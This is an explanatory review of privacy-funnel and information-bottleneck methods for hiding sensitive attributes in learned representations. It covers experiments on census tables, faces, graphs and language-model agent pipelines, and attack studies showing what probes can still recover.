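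The bottleneck retains much less information, so this doesn't mean that it hides S better for a given amount retained. Regressions recovered the chosen numerical feature poorly from its representations, and Machado de Freitas and Geiger judge that such representations can be considered useless for an arbitrary later task.

The same split appears in the fairness results. The conditional fairness bottleneck had the lowest discrimination on most of the data sets. On Adult, with a Z of 32 numbers, most methods had some setting at which the probes predicted income at least as accurately as from the original records, and with less discrimination. The conditional privacy funnel with side information did this while also keeping the input recoverable. Machado de Freitas and Geiger describe it as a middle ground between the bottleneck and the plain funnel, with two weights that determine how close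 it is to each. The claim in the 2025 abstract is stronger, that the method "frequently outperforms existing approaches". Whether the 2022 results support this depends on how much the holder values fidelity. The bottleneck was better and simpler for predicting one label fairly when nothing else was needed.

The bottleneck with side information gave some of the most accurate label predictions, but its predictions were more discriminatory than those of the funnel with side information, most clearly on the Dutch dataset. Its decoder led the representations to keep much of the information in the input, but they leaked little about the sensitive attribute. The reconstruction weight is always below 1, so the compression term outweighs the reconstruction term.

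Across all the models, representations that leaked more also led to more discrimination. This is partly because a classifier that reads only Z can treat the two groups differently only to the extent that Z differs between them, so low leakage limits discrimination. But low discrimination does not imply low leakage, because a classifier might ignore S and treat both groups alike even if Z contained S outright. Someone who measures only the fairness of the predictions therefore learns little about what an attacker could extract.

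### The size of Z and the size of the table

Leakage grew with the number of coordinates in Z, while accuracy on the label improved little. Machado de Freitas and Geiger offer two explanations. A small Z forces compression whatever the loss weights are, which limits both leakage and fidelity. A larger Z also weakens the influence of S on the decoder, which receives S as one extra number alongside the coordinates of Z. S is one input in three when Z has two coordinates and one in 33 when Z has 32. They believe this dilution reduces the incentive to leave S out of Z.

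The size of Z may therefore account for some of the gap between the 2020 results, in which two-number representations leaked very little, and the "substantial information leakage" that Machado de Freitas and Geiger report. The size of Z is also a privacy setting, because doubling it changes the trade-off between task information and leakage even if both loss weights stay the same.

The methods were easier to tell apart on the larger datasets than on the smaller ones, probably in part because of sampling error. In the 2020 COMPAS experiment, the test set had 1,852 defendants in two groups of nearly equal size, so a measured discrimination of 0.04 is compatible with a true value of zero. Several of the differences in the paper's COMPAS table are smaller than that and cannot be used to rank the methods.

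Small tables are common in industry, and according to the 2025 abstract, these methods are often especially relevant when tabular data is scarce. According to the 2022 version, however, the weak results on small data sets are a clear limitation, and neural networks struggle with small tables in general.

### Feeding the classifier a neutral value of S

The label predictor in the conditional objectives receives S as well as Z, so whoever runs it can set S to any value at prediction time. Machado de Freitas and Geiger tried the true value, the opposite value, and ½ for everyone.

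The effect is easy to see because the predictor is a single logistic layer. It takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of Z, adds a fixed amount if S is 1, and converts the resulting score to a probability. Suppose two people have identical representations, and the score is −0.3 when S is 0 and 0.7 when S is 1. If the first person's true S is 0 and the second's is 1, the predictor gives them probabilities of 43 and 67 per cent. Swapping their values of S swaps the probabilities. Setting S to ½ gives both a score of 0.2 and a probability of 55 per cent. Training uses only 0 and 1, but a logistic layer's score at ½ is always midway between its scores at those values.

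Using ½ instead of the true value reduced discrimination and left accuracy about the same. De Freitas and Geiger also present this intervention as one of the main results in the 2025 version. The conditional fairness bottleneck was sufficient for the intervention, so a data holder who wants only a fair classifier does not need a decoder.

The better choice between the opposite value of S and ½ differed between data sets, and Machado de Freitas and Geiger could not trace the difference to the relation between Y and S. Leakage left in Z may explain this. If Z were independent of S, swapping the values would only exchange the two groups' rates, and the gap would stay the same size. The opposite value can therefore reduce discrimination only when Z still differs between the groups, so that the swap offsets an advantage already present in Z. Likewise, any discrimination that remains at ½ must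 come from Z.

Accuracy could hold up when S is replaced with ½ because a logistic layer cannot use a code that must be read differently depending on S. In the two-bit example, N gives the label exactly once S is known, but a high N indicates opposite labels in the two groups, and a weighted sum cannot represent that reversal. Training with a logistic layer therefore pushes the encoder towards information that has the same relation to the label in both groups, which is still useful when S is ½. A more flexible predictor might learn the reversal, and replacing S with ½ could then destroy its accuracy.

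Machado de Freitas and Geiger make no assumption about how S affects anything else in the record, and they do not present the output as what would have happened to a person of the other sex or race. The intervention changes only the predictions, so anyone who receives Z can infer as much about S from it as before.

### Training with few labels

Task labels are often slow to collect, since a loan has to mature or two years have to pass after a person's release. Machado de Freitas and Geiger therefore trained the funnel with side information on tables in which only 4 to 256 records per class had labels, or as few as eight people when there are two classes. They set the reconstruction weight to 1 and varied the label weight.

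At that weight, the exact objective has the same value for all representations that hide S equally well, unless labels are used to distinguish between them. On Dutch, a few labels raised the accuracy of probes on the task label, while the representation hid S about as well as without labels. On Adult, the label predictor approached its fully supervised performance as the number of labels grew.

The experiments compared the funnel with a semi-supervised version of the fair autoencoder. On the Dutch dataset, the autoencoder's representations gave similar accuracy to the funnel's but more discrimination and more leakage. On the other datasets, accuracy and discrimination were similar, but the autoencoder's leakage was much higher. The autoencoder's own label predictor was not useful on Adult at any label weight. On Dutch, it discriminated less than the funnel's predictor but was less accurate.

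The comparison is not quite fair to the autoencoder, because Machado de Freitas and Geiger left out its main protection, a penalty that makes the representations of the two groups look alike. They suspect that the encoder's access to S caused the extra leakage, which is plausible, but the missing penalty may also have contributed. When they added the same penalty to their own objective, it brought no benefit.

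### What the probes can miss

All of these leakage results depend on the choice of classifier, and a different choice can reverse the conclusion, as the 2020 experiments on COMPAS show. In that dataset, always guessing the more common value of S would be right about 51 per cent of the time.

| Representation | Logistic regression guesses S | Random forest guesses S |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional privacy funnel | 54–60% | 52–56% |
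| Privacy-preserving autoencoder | 46–62% | 96–99% |
| Fair autoencoder | 45–59% | 96–100% |

A holder who tested only with logistic regression would have found nothing wrong with the two autoencoders, and would have preferred them, at their best settings, to the funnel. But the forest recovered the attribute almost perfectly from both autoencoders. On the funnel's representations, the forest did worse than logistic regression, so testing with the forest alone would have understated the leakage. The table does not rule out a third attacker that does better than either.

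The probes in the 2022 comparison were also weaker than a real attacker could be. They were trained on only part of the test set, with fixed settings, and used only Z as input. An attacker who could run the encoder could pass their own records through it to get many more training examples, and might combine Z with facts they already knew, such as a person's job or address. Low probe accuracy therefore shows only that these classifiers failed, not that the representation is private, while high accuracy is firm evidence of a leak.

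Machado de Freitas and Geiger state that their methods don't guarantee privacy for individuals, that any record may reveal something private, and that they use the word "privacy" loosely, following earlier work. They advise caution in using the methods to share private data. An attacker accuracy of 53 per cent on COMPAS, within the random forest's range for the funnel, could mean that the encoder revealed S outright for one defendant in twenty.

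## Training experiments on faces, graphs and language-model agents

A data holder can at least delete the sex or race column from a census table. Photographs, graphs of film ratings and the working state of a language model have no such column, and traces of the sensitive attribute can appear anywhere in them.

### Faces

A face-recognition network converts a photograph into an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers, and gives photographs of the same person similar embeddings. The embedding also reveals a lot about the person's gender and race. In *Deep Privacy Funnel Model*, Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel (2024) trained a funnel that transforms the embedding before release. X is the embedding, S is gender or race, and Z is the released list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. They kept the recognition networks fixed, after training with ArcFace or AdaFace, two standard face-recognition losses. They trained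 the funnel on two sets of labelled faces, Morph and FairFace, of which only FairFace has a balanced mix of genders and races.

The loss rewards the encoder when a decoder can reconstruct X from Z, and a weight α sets the penalty for leakage. Razeghi and colleagues measured usefulness by how well the system recognised people, although the loss does not include this task. They used the true match rate on a separate benchmark, IJB-C, which is the share of genuine pairs (two images of the same person) that the system accepts when its threshold also lets through one in ten impostor pairs. Accepting pairs at random would give a rate of 10 per cent. Before the funnel, the ArcFace network reached 99.6 per cent.

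The table gives results for that network on FairFace, with a Z of 512 numbers. A support vector classifier, a standard probe, made the guesses, and MINE estimated the leakage. Leakage cannot exceed 1 bit for gender or 2.52 bits for race. The funnels for gender and race were separate models with nearly equal match rates, so the table shows match rates only for the gender model.

| Version | α | True match rate | Gender guessed | Gender leakage (bits) | Race guessed | Race leakage (bits) |
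|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 0.1 | 93.8% | 91.7% | 0.68 | 94.5% | 1.09 |
| Discriminative | 1 | 84.0% | 85.9% | 0.68 | 91.4% | 1.01 |
| Discriminative | 10 | 61.0% | 60.5% | 0.59 | 76.2% | 0.83 |
| Generative | 0.1 | 92.2% | 91.4% | 0.82 | 94.4% | 1.55 |
| Generative | 1 | 74.1% | 86.8% | 0.86 | 92.0% | 1.75 |
| Generative | 10 | 68.0% | 79.5% | 0.83 | 87.2% | 1.71 |

The discriminative version is the ordinary funnel, which releases Z. At α = 0.1 it lowered the match rate by almost six points and barely affected the gender probe, which had scored 92.7 per cent on the original embeddings. At α = 10 the probe did little better than chance, but the system missed about 40 per cent of genuine pairs. The AdaFace network with a Z of 128 numbers did worse, with a match rate of 21 per cent, about twice what random acceptance would give, and a gender probe score of 54.6 per cent.

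Race was harder to hide. At α = 10 the probe still identified it correctly 76.2 per cent of the time, although no group makes up more than 30 per cent of the test faces. The probe scored 75.3 per cent on the original embeddings, X, but that score is not a valid baseline for how much the funnel hid. At α = 0.1 the probe scored 94.5 per cent on the funnel's output, Z, which cannot contain more information about race than X. The probes before and after the funnel must therefore have differed in strength or in the data they used, so only comparisons between values of α are safe.

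The probe results and the leakage estimates are also inconsistent. Always guessing the more common gender on Morph would be right about 84.5 per cent of the time, and at α = 10 the gender probe scored between 84.3 and 84.8 per cent in every discriminative model, so it had apparently learned nothing from Z. Yet for one of these models, MINE estimated a leakage of 0.42 bits out of a possible 0.62, enough for a good attacker to be right about 90 per cent of the time. For race on Morph, the mismatch is reversed. With a Z of 512 numbers and α = 10, the probe was right 99.7 per cent of the time, which requires about 0.9 bits of leakage, but MINE estimated only 0.56.

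The training procedure may explain some of the remaining leakage. In the published equations, the encoder and the classifier that predicts S from Z are both updated to make the classifier's predictions worse. Ordinary adversarial training updates the classifier to improve its predictions. A classifier trained to predict badly can satisfy the loss while Z still reveals S. If the code follows the equations, the penalty is much weaker than one would expect from α.

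Small differences in match rate mean little. The shorter conference paper, Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel's *Deep Variational Privacy Funnel* (2024), reports the same leakage and probe figures as the extended version for a Z of 256 numbers, but some of its match rates differ by almost five points.

Some leakage is also inherent in the task. If Z is good enough to match a face to a photograph of a known person, the recipient can usually learn that person's gender from the photograph.

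### Releasing synthetic data instead

In the generative version, the encoder still turns X into Z, but a generator then turns Z into synthetic data, and the recipient sees only that data. The chain becomes S–X–Z–synthetic data, so the synthetic data cannot reveal more about S than Z does. The aim is to keep as much information about X as possible in the synthetic data while limiting what it reveals about S.

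This version penalises an upper bound on leakage and has no classifier for S. The bound combines a compression term with the reconstruction error of a decoder that receives S, as in the conditional privacy funnel. A designer could also give this decoder equal numbers of each value of S to produce a balanced data set, though Razeghi and colleagues note that balance alone would not make a model trained on the data fair.

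Their experiments test the generative loss but hardly test the release of synthetic data, because the leakage figures in the table describe Z and the image examples are only a proof of concept. The loss performed poorly in these experiments. Raising α from 0.1 to 10 cut the match rate by 24 points, while the estimated leakage stayed the same for gender and rose for race. The probes became less accurate, but at α = 10 they still identified gender 79.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the discriminative version.

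The form of the loss suggests why. The compression term penalises every bit Z keeps about the face, whether or not it concerns gender, so a high α directly harms recognition. The loss also depends on a second decoder, which reconstructs X from Z alone. That decoder does better when Z includes gender, so the loss still partly favours keeping gender in Z.

### Graphs

Face images are separate records, but people in a social network or a ratings database are connected. In *Graph Privacy Funnel* (2025), Lin, Lan and Cao trained funnels on film ratings, citation networks and knowledge graphs. Their encoder is a graph neural network, in which each layer updates a node's numbers by combining them with its neighbours'. With two layers, a user's representation depends on the films they rated and on the other people who rated those films.

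In a graph, X is a person's whole neighbourhood, so the sensitive attribute S can reach the representation Z through the neighbours even if the person's own record contains no information about it. In the MovieLens data, which has about a million ratings from 6,040 users, the only input for each user was an ID number, and an attacker could still infer gender from the representations. A user's attributes can also leak through the representations of films, which carry information about their audiences. An attacker can therefore look at the films a user rated to infer that user's age.

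Linked records also complicate the loss, because its information terms no longer split neatly into one term per record. Lin and colleagues assume that each node's representation depends only on the part of the graph around it and is independent of the other representations, an assumption that linked records strain. The loss is then

I(X;Z) − β·I(Y;Z|S),

where Y is the rating or link to predict. This is the conditional fairness bottleneck with a graph in place of a record, so despite the name it rewards only information about the task. It needs an encoder and one decoder, which receives Z and S, and no adversary. The decoder receives each node's own S. Apart from the general pressure to compress, nothing in the loss limits what a neighbour's representation reveals.

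The attacker is a client who receives the representations and knows S for some nodes but does not know the encoder, whereas the attacker in the face study is allowed to know it. The table compares the funnel on MovieLens with two adversarial methods, GAL-W and CFC. Rating error is the root mean square error, in stars. The attack score for gender is the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. For age and occupation it is the macro-F1, which averages over classes and ranges from 0 to 1.

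| Hidden attribute | Measure | No protection | Graph funnel | GAL-W | CFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Attack score | 0.753 | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.524 |
| Gender | Rating error | 0.870 | 0.905 | 0.981 | 0.927 |
| Age | Attack score | 0.192 | 0.086 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Age | Rating error | 0.870 | 0.871 | 1.213 | 0.988 |
| Occupation | Attack score | 0.048 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.039 |
| Occupation | Rating error | 0.870 | 0.904 | 0.911 | 0.904 |

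The funnel had the lowest attack score for all three attributes, and no method had a lower rating error. Its results also varied less between runs than those of the adversarial methods. The gap on age depends partly on which method the funnel is compared with, since a second variant of GAL had a rating error of 0.876 and an attack score of 0.110. The occupation result is weaker evidence for the funnel, because the attack performed poorly even without protection.

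Lin and colleagues also tried attacks that use the representations of nodes 1, 4, 8, 16, 24 or 32 links away from the target. The most effective attacks used the target's own representation or those of nodes one link away, especially when protection was weak. Increasing the privacy weight generally weakened the attacks, although the loss does not directly limit leakage through neighbours.

In the citation networks, the task was to predict which papers cite each other, and S was a paper's category. The attacker's classifier also used neighbouring representations. On the Cora network, with one type of encoder, the funnel reduced the attack score from 0.763 to 0.348, while the AUC for predicting citations fell from 0.921 to 0.885. But the estimated leakage plotted for Cora fell only from about 2.6 to 2.2 bits. Cora has seven categories, so the leakage can be at most 2.8 bits. As with the faces,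 either the attacker missed most of the leaked information or the estimator overstated the leakage.

The method did badly on one of two attributes in a knowledge graph of English words. The attack score fell by only 8 per cent, from 0.754 to 0.693, while the mean reciprocal rank, which measures the accuracy of link prediction, fell by about 71 per cent, from 0.462 to 0.133.

It is hard to tell what produced the gains because the "no protection" baseline differs from the protected models in two ways. In the experiments, β weights the compression term, so a larger β means more privacy, the reverse of its role in the formula. The baseline sets β = 0, which removes the compression term, but Lin and colleagues also stopped giving S to the decoder. The improvement could therefore come from compression, from the decoder's access to S, or from both.

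### Language-model agents

In a pipeline of language-model agents, each agent does one part of a job and passes its output to the next. Asif and Amiri (2026) trained pipelines of two to five agents in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The first agent interprets the request and the second reasons about it. Longer pipelines add agents that refine, rewrite and check the answer. Agent i also has a private context Sᵢ that its output Zᵢ should not reveal. In two of the three benchmarks, Sᵢ was information about the system, such as an embedding of a private prompt or an indicator of the agent's policy, rather than an attribute of a person.

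The training loss is

task loss of the final answer + Σ βᵢ·I(Sᵢ;Zᵢ),

with a separate privacy weight βᵢ for each agent. Asif and Amiri do not call this a privacy funnel, but it has the same trade-off as the version that balances task information against leakage without a compression term. One difference matters, which is that each agent reads its own Sᵢ. The chain S–X–Z fails if X means the rest of the agent's input, so the leakage identity does not apply and the loss needs a direct estimate of I(Sᵢ;Zᵢ).

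That estimate comes from MINE, which uses a small network for each agent. In each training step, the pipeline produces an answer, the MINE networks update to raise their estimates of leakage, and the agents update to lower the total loss. As in adversarial training, an agent can therefore lower the penalty by hiding Sᵢ from its MINE network without removing it from the output.

The agents were open-weight models with two to seven billion parameters. The table shows results on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The attacker is a separate classifier that tries to infer Sᵢ from the agents' outputs.

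| Pipeline | Training | Estimated leakage | Questions answered correctly | Attacker correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, 2 agents | Ordinary | 0.49 | 95% | 58% |
| Llama 7B, 2 agents | With penalty | 0.06 | 89% | 19% |
| Llama 7B, 5 agents | Ordinary | 1.05 | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 7B, 5 agents | With penalty | 0.14 | 81% | 30% |
| Llama 3B, 5 agents | Ordinary | 1.12 | 77% | 80% |
| Llama 3B, 5 agents | With penalty | 0.33 | 71% | 46% |

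The penalty lowered accuracy by about six points in each of these pipelines and the attacker's success by 34 to 49 points. Results on financial questions were similar. But the attacker still succeeded nearly half the time against the five-agent pipeline of smaller models. The tables do not include the success rate of blind guessing, so it's unclear how much of the remaining success reflects leakage.

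The third benchmark, PrivacyLens, tests whether an agent's final action reveals private details such as whose data is involved and who receives it. For the smallest model with two agents, the penalty reduced the attacker's success from 61 to 25 per cent, while the share of helpful actions fell from 90 to 86 per cent. Asif and Amiri also report that "overall success", which they define for this benchmark as the share of helpful actions multiplied by the share of blocked attacks, rose from 0.12 to 0.65. By that formula the ordinary pipeline scores 0.35, so the score slightly less than doubled.

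Asif and Amiri argue that leakage compounds along a pipeline of agents. They prove that if the agents' secrets are independent and agent i leaks at most εᵢ about its own secret, then the final output of N agents leaks at most Σ 2ᴺ⁻ⁱ·εᵢ about all the secrets together. For five agents that each leak up to 0.1 bits, this bound is 3.1 bits.

Their own assumptions give a much lower limit. The final output can reveal at most εₙ about the last agent's secret. Anything it reveals about earlier secrets to someone who already knows the last one must have passed through the previous agent's output, so this part cannot exceed what that output revealed about them. Repeating the argument back to the first agent gives a limit equal to the sum of the local limits, ε₁ + … + εₙ, which is 0.5 bits in the example.

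The experiments do not show compounding either. Under ordinary training, the estimated leakage of the 7B pipeline rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. Asif and Amiri take this as support for the theorem, but the figure is the average of what each agent reveals about its own secret, which the theorem takes as given. The theorem limits what the final output reveals about all the secrets together, and they do not report that quantity.

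### Three meanings of "useful"

The studies differ in what training rewards and in how the researchers then judged usefulness.

| Study | What training rewards | How the researchers measured usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Razeghi and colleagues | Reconstructing the face embedding | Matching photographs of the same person |
| Lin and colleagues | Predicting ratings or links | Accuracy of those predictions |
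| Asif and Amiri | Correct final answers | Correct answers or helpful actions |

The face study has the hardest test of usefulness, because it trains for one purpose and measures performance on another. This suits the two-term funnel, which has no fixed task, but it makes a loss in match rate hard to interpret. The funnel might have removed information that recognition needs, or used its capacity on details of the embedding that don't help tell people apart.

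The other two studies reward performance on the task they later measure, so a small loss in accuracy is easier to achieve and does not show how well Z would work for other uses. A rating error of 0.905 stars and 81 per cent of medical questions correct are on different scales, and the attackers differ too. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 for gender, but a macro-F1 of 0.086 for age has to be judged against the mix of age groups. Ranking the methods would require training all of them on the same data and attacking them with the same classifiers.

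No published study appears to have measured a privacy-funnel encoder in a system in real use.

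## What attackers recover from protected representations

The people who train a protected encoder usually choose both the attribute to hide and the probe that tests whether it is hidden. Attack studies look for attributes the designers did not try to hide, build a stronger attacker for the one they did, or do both.

### Overlearning

One proposal for protecting the inputs to an online service is to run the first layers of a network on the user's device and send only their output, Z. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) tested what the recipient could infer from Z. Their attacker has half as many labelled examples as the training set and can run the encoder on them. The attacker trains a small network to predict the sensitive attribute S from Z, then applies it to representations of new inputs.

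The table gives the attacker's accuracy, in per cent, on the last layer before the output. The last two columns are for encoders trained to hide the attribute.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Blind guess | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Three-term objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Race | 43 | 62 | 53 | 53 |
| Gender | Which of 500 people | under 2 | 34 | 30 | 11 |
| Indoors or outdoors | Which of 365 kinds of place | under 2 | 31 | 13 | 2 |
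| Risk of death | Age band | 16 | 33 | 32 | 27 |

Song and Shmatikov use the term overlearning for a network that is trained on one simple task but also encodes attributes that are not part of the task. They found that this happened even for attribute values that never occurred in training. They trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then attacked the classifiers' representations of faces of four races. The attacker identified race correctly 61 to 62 per cent of the time, about as often as when the classifier had trained on all four. No leakage penalty could have prevented this, because if everyone in the training data has the same race, S is constant and I(S;Z) is already zero for every encoder.

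Song and Shmatikov also built an attack for protected representations. The attacker first trains a network to predict S from raw inputs. They then train a small network to convert each protected Z into the features that the first network computes for the same input, and guess S from the converted features. Against adversarial training, this raised accuracy on identity from 30 to 40 per cent and on race from 53 to 59 per cent. Converting Z cannot add information about S, so the plain attack must have missed some of it. The gain was smaller against the three-term objective, from 11 to 16 per cent for identity and about one point for race. Song and Shmatikov attribute the smaller gain to the objective's compression term, which removes information about X in general.

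In the three-term objective, a larger weight on compression lowered the attacker's accuracy but sometimes kept the network from learning its task. On three data sets, a larger weight on leakage hurt task performance without lowering the attacker's accuracy. Song and Shmatikov attribute this to the reconstruction error in the variational bound, which dominated the loss and kept information about X in Z.

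"Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes" concludes that censoring cannot suppress overlearned attributes, but its results are more mixed. With the three-term objective, the attacker's accuracy at inferring the kind of place fell from 31 to 2 per cent, while task accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. But when a face-recognition network was trained in the same way, its task accuracy fell from 77 to 30 per cent, and the attacker could still tell 82 per cent of the time whether two faces came from the same photograph, against 69 per cent for a blind guess. Whether censoring works seems to depend on the task, the attribute and the weights in the objective.

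### What the label already reveals

Some of the information in that table was impossible to hide. A person's identity determines their gender in the data, so a representation that reveals gender also rules out about half of the 500 people. Song and Shmatikov describe their hidden attributes as statistically unrelated to the task, which cannot be true here.

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) call this part fundamental leakage in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*. It is what the task label alone reveals about another attribute. They measure it by how often the best attacker who sees only Y guesses S correctly. In the two-bit example, that attacker is right 90 per cent of the time.

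People do not always realise that a label they share is connected to a sensitive attribute. In LFWA+, a collection of labelled face photographs, the label "attractive" has a correlation of −0.31 with "male", so someone who lets a service rate their attractiveness also gives it some evidence of their gender. In this case, the evidence makes guesses of gender only slightly more accurate. Stadler and colleagues suggest that providers test for such links and tell users about them.

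To measure what a representation adds, they compare two attackers. One sees only the label, and the other sees the label and the representation. The multiplicative gain is

log₂ (accuracy with Z and Y ÷ accuracy with Y alone).

An attacker whose accuracy rises from 90 to 95 per cent gains 0.078 bits. One whose accuracy doubles gains 1 bit, whether from 50 to 100 per cent or from 1 to 2 per cent.

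### The least-privilege theorem

In computer security, the principle of least privilege gives each program only the access its job requires. Researchers had suggested that representations should similarly contain what the task needs "and nothing else". Stadler and colleagues formalized this idea by defining a representation as satisfying the principle with parameter γ if no attribute has a gain above γ. The condition covers every attribute that depends on X, Y and independent noise, including attributes nobody has thought of.

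The definition must condition on the label Y. Otherwise, the principle would fail trivially, because one could invent an attribute that is almost a copy of Y, and any useful representation would reveal it.

The theorem assumes that X and Y take finitely many values and that every label has positive probability for every input. Under those conditions, for any encoder, if no attribute has a gain above γ, the task information cannot exceed γ either. This is true whether task information is measured as I(Y;Z) or as the multiplicative gain in accuracy on the label over blind guessing.

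The proof uses a known formula for the largest gain any attribute can have. For an attacker who does not know the label, it is

log₂ Σ_z max_x p(z|x).

Maximal leakage measures an attacker's largest gain in predicting any attribute of the input. To compute it, one adds up, over all outputs z, the highest probability with which any input produces z. If the attacker knows the label is y, the highest probability is taken only over inputs that are possible under y, and one then uses the y that gives the largest sum. By assumption every input is possible under every label, so both formulas give the same number, and knowing the label does not lower the largest gain. The label is an attribute of the input, so the gain in predicting it cannot exceed maximal leakage. Maximal leakage is also at least as large as I(Y;Z).

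For example, suppose X has four equally common values, a, b, c and d. The encoder outputs whether X is in {a, b} or {c, d}, and the label agrees with that pair 90 per cent of the time. Each output has probability 1 for some input, so the sum is 2 and the largest gain is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The task information is 0.531 bits. Accuracy on the label rises from 50 to 90 per cent, a gain of log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits. Both are below the theorem's limit of 1 bit.

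The attribute S with a gain of 1 bit records the value of X, plus a random number from 1 to 9 whenever X is in the pair the label points to. If the label points to {a, b}, then a and b have probability 0.45 each, and c and d have 0.05 each. S therefore has 20 equally likely values given the label, and someone who knows only the label guesses it correctly 5 per cent of the time. Someone who also sees Z guesses correctly 10 per cent of the time. Accuracy doubles, but the attacker is still wrong 90 per cent of the time, and nobody would regard this attribute as sensitive.

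The exception is a label that X fully determines. If the label in the example always agrees with the pair, only a and b are possible under one label and only c and d under the other. The sum in the formula is then 1 for each label, and its logarithm is zero. Releasing the label gives the recipient exactly the information the task needs. The two-bit example is also an exception, because X contains Y.

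If the label disagrees with the pair for even one input in a million, the exception no longer applies and the largest gain jumps from zero to 1 bit. The attribute with this gain has two million equally likely values, and Z doubles the chance of guessing it, from one in two million to one in a million. On average, Z reveals about 0.00002 bits about X beyond the label. The theorem is correct, but in such cases it shows only that some attribute leaks in relative terms, which may not matter to anyone.

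Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower class of attributes might allow a better trade-off. They also argue that their measure is weaker than local differential privacy because it averages over people instead of protecting each one. They consider the assumption about labels realistic, since people disagree about labels such as "smiling" or "attractive".

### Twelve attributes of a face

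The theorem does not show whether the exposed attributes are ones people care about. Stadler and colleagues address this with experiments on 13,143 photographs from LFWA+. They gave a fifth to the attacker and split the rest into about 8,400 for training and 2,100 for evaluation. They chose 12 attributes for which they expected labels to be uncertain, including "smiling", "oval face" and "pale skin". They used each attribute in turn as the task, and the attacker tried to infer the others.

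The encoder was a small convolutional network, and Z was its last hidden layer. The label-only attacker counted how often each value of S occurred with each label. The other attacker trained a random forest of 50 trees on Z and the true label. The results are averages over five runs of each experiment.

For each of the 12 tasks, at least one attribute had a larger gain than the network's gain in accuracy on the task. A network trained to recognise smiles revealed whether the person was white. One trained to recognise oval faces revealed a lot about gender, and one trained to recognise heavy make-up revealed pale skin and attractiveness.

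Stadler and colleagues then retrained the encoder for each task to hide the most exposed attribute, using gradient reversal, a form of adversarial training. Leakage of that attribute fell, but for every task another attribute's gain still exceeded the task's, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect.

This result goes beyond the theorem, which guarantees only that some attribute, possibly an artificial one, will be exposed. Here the exposed attributes included race and gender. However, the two gains are hard to compare because both depend on how evenly the classes are split. If 80 per cent of people have the same task label and the network predicts the label with 90 per cent accuracy, its gain is 0.17 bits. An attacker who raises accuracy on an evenly split attribute from 50 to 57 per cent has a gain of 0.19 bits, which exceeds the task's gain even though the improvement is modest.

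The pattern also appeared in other settings:

- **Other networks and layers.** It held for a larger image network, ResNet-18, and for earlier layers of the small network. Earlier layers leaked slightly more, but the differences were not significant.
- **Hospital records.** With 5.2 million Texas discharge records from 2013 and 18 columns, every task exposed at least one other column more than it gained in accuracy.
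- **Census records.** An adversarially trained encoder that predicted income on the Adult data set had a higher gain for two of the four attributes tested (age, education, race and sex), and a lower one for the other two.
- **Gradient sharing.** In collaborative training, each user keeps their data and sends the provider only the change their data would make to the network's parameters. An attacker who saw these gradients could still find at least one attribute with a gain above the task's, though gains were smaller than for an attacker who saw Z directly.

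None of these training methods penalises I(X;Z), so the experiments don't test the compression term of the three-term objective. They cover training that hides nothing and adversarial training that hides one attribute.

### Compression against attributes nobody named

Atashin and colleagues studied that term on its own. Their loss is an information bottleneck with a weight β between 0 and 1 on I(X;Z) and no leakage penalty. After training, the attacker uses the encoder and some labelled examples to train a network that predicts S.

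CelebA is a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. In one experiment on it, the task was to recognise gender while the attacker tried to detect heavy make-up. Another paired smiling with a slightly open mouth. A further experiment used 70,000 handwritten digits, coloured red, green or blue at random. The task was to recognise the digit while the attacker tried to detect the colour, or the reverse.

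Raising β lowered both the attacker's accuracy and MINE's estimate of the leakage. Shrinking Z from 128 to 64 dimensions on CelebA, and from 64 to 8 on the digits, lowered leakage further. On the digits, the encoder could leak less without predicting the task label less accurately.

A short calculation explains why compression can protect an attribute that the designer never considered. Since Z depends on the label only through X, what Z reveals about the input beyond the label is I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z). No attribute that depends on X, Y and independent noise can leak more than that beyond the label:

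I(S;Z|Y) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z).

An encoder that keeps only the information the task needs keeps no extra information about other attributes. For a coloured digit, identifying which of ten equally common digits it is takes 3.32 bits, and its colour adds another 1.58 bits. Limiting the encoder to 3.32 bits protects the colour only if all of those bits are used for the digit, since 3.32 bits would also be enough to encode the colour completely.

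This bound limits an average, while the theorem concerns a ratio, so the two are compatible. In the example with four values, the surplus is 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits. With one disagreement in a million it is 0.00002 bits, although the largest multiplicative gain is 1 bit in both cases. A designer who cares about average information can therefore get much closer to least privilege than the theorem seems to allow, provided the label is nearly certain given X. When labels are noisy, a useful representation must carry surplus information, which may reveal some attribute.

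The bound does not cover fundamental leakage. Gender and heavy make-up are strongly related in CelebA, so an encoder that predicts gender reveals a lot about make-up even if its surplus is zero. In the digit experiments, colour is independent of the digit, which is the most favourable case for compression.

The evidence for this defence is also narrower than Stadler and colleagues' evidence against least privilege. Atashin and colleagues tested one attribute per task, while Stadler and colleagues searched 11 attributes for the one that leaked most. A compressed encoder might have hidden make-up but exposed another attribute. In Song and Shmatikov's experiments, a compression weight large enough to lower the attacker's accuracy sometimes also stopped the network from learning its task.

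### Hiding one named attribute

The privacy funnel aims only to limit leakage about one attribute that the holder names in advance, which is a narrower goal than least privilege, as Stadler and colleagues note. The theorem does not rule this out, and in their experiments gradient reversal did reduce leakage of the attribute it targeted. Hiding one attribute can still reduce accuracy when the label's frequency differs between groups, according to Zhao and colleagues' bound.

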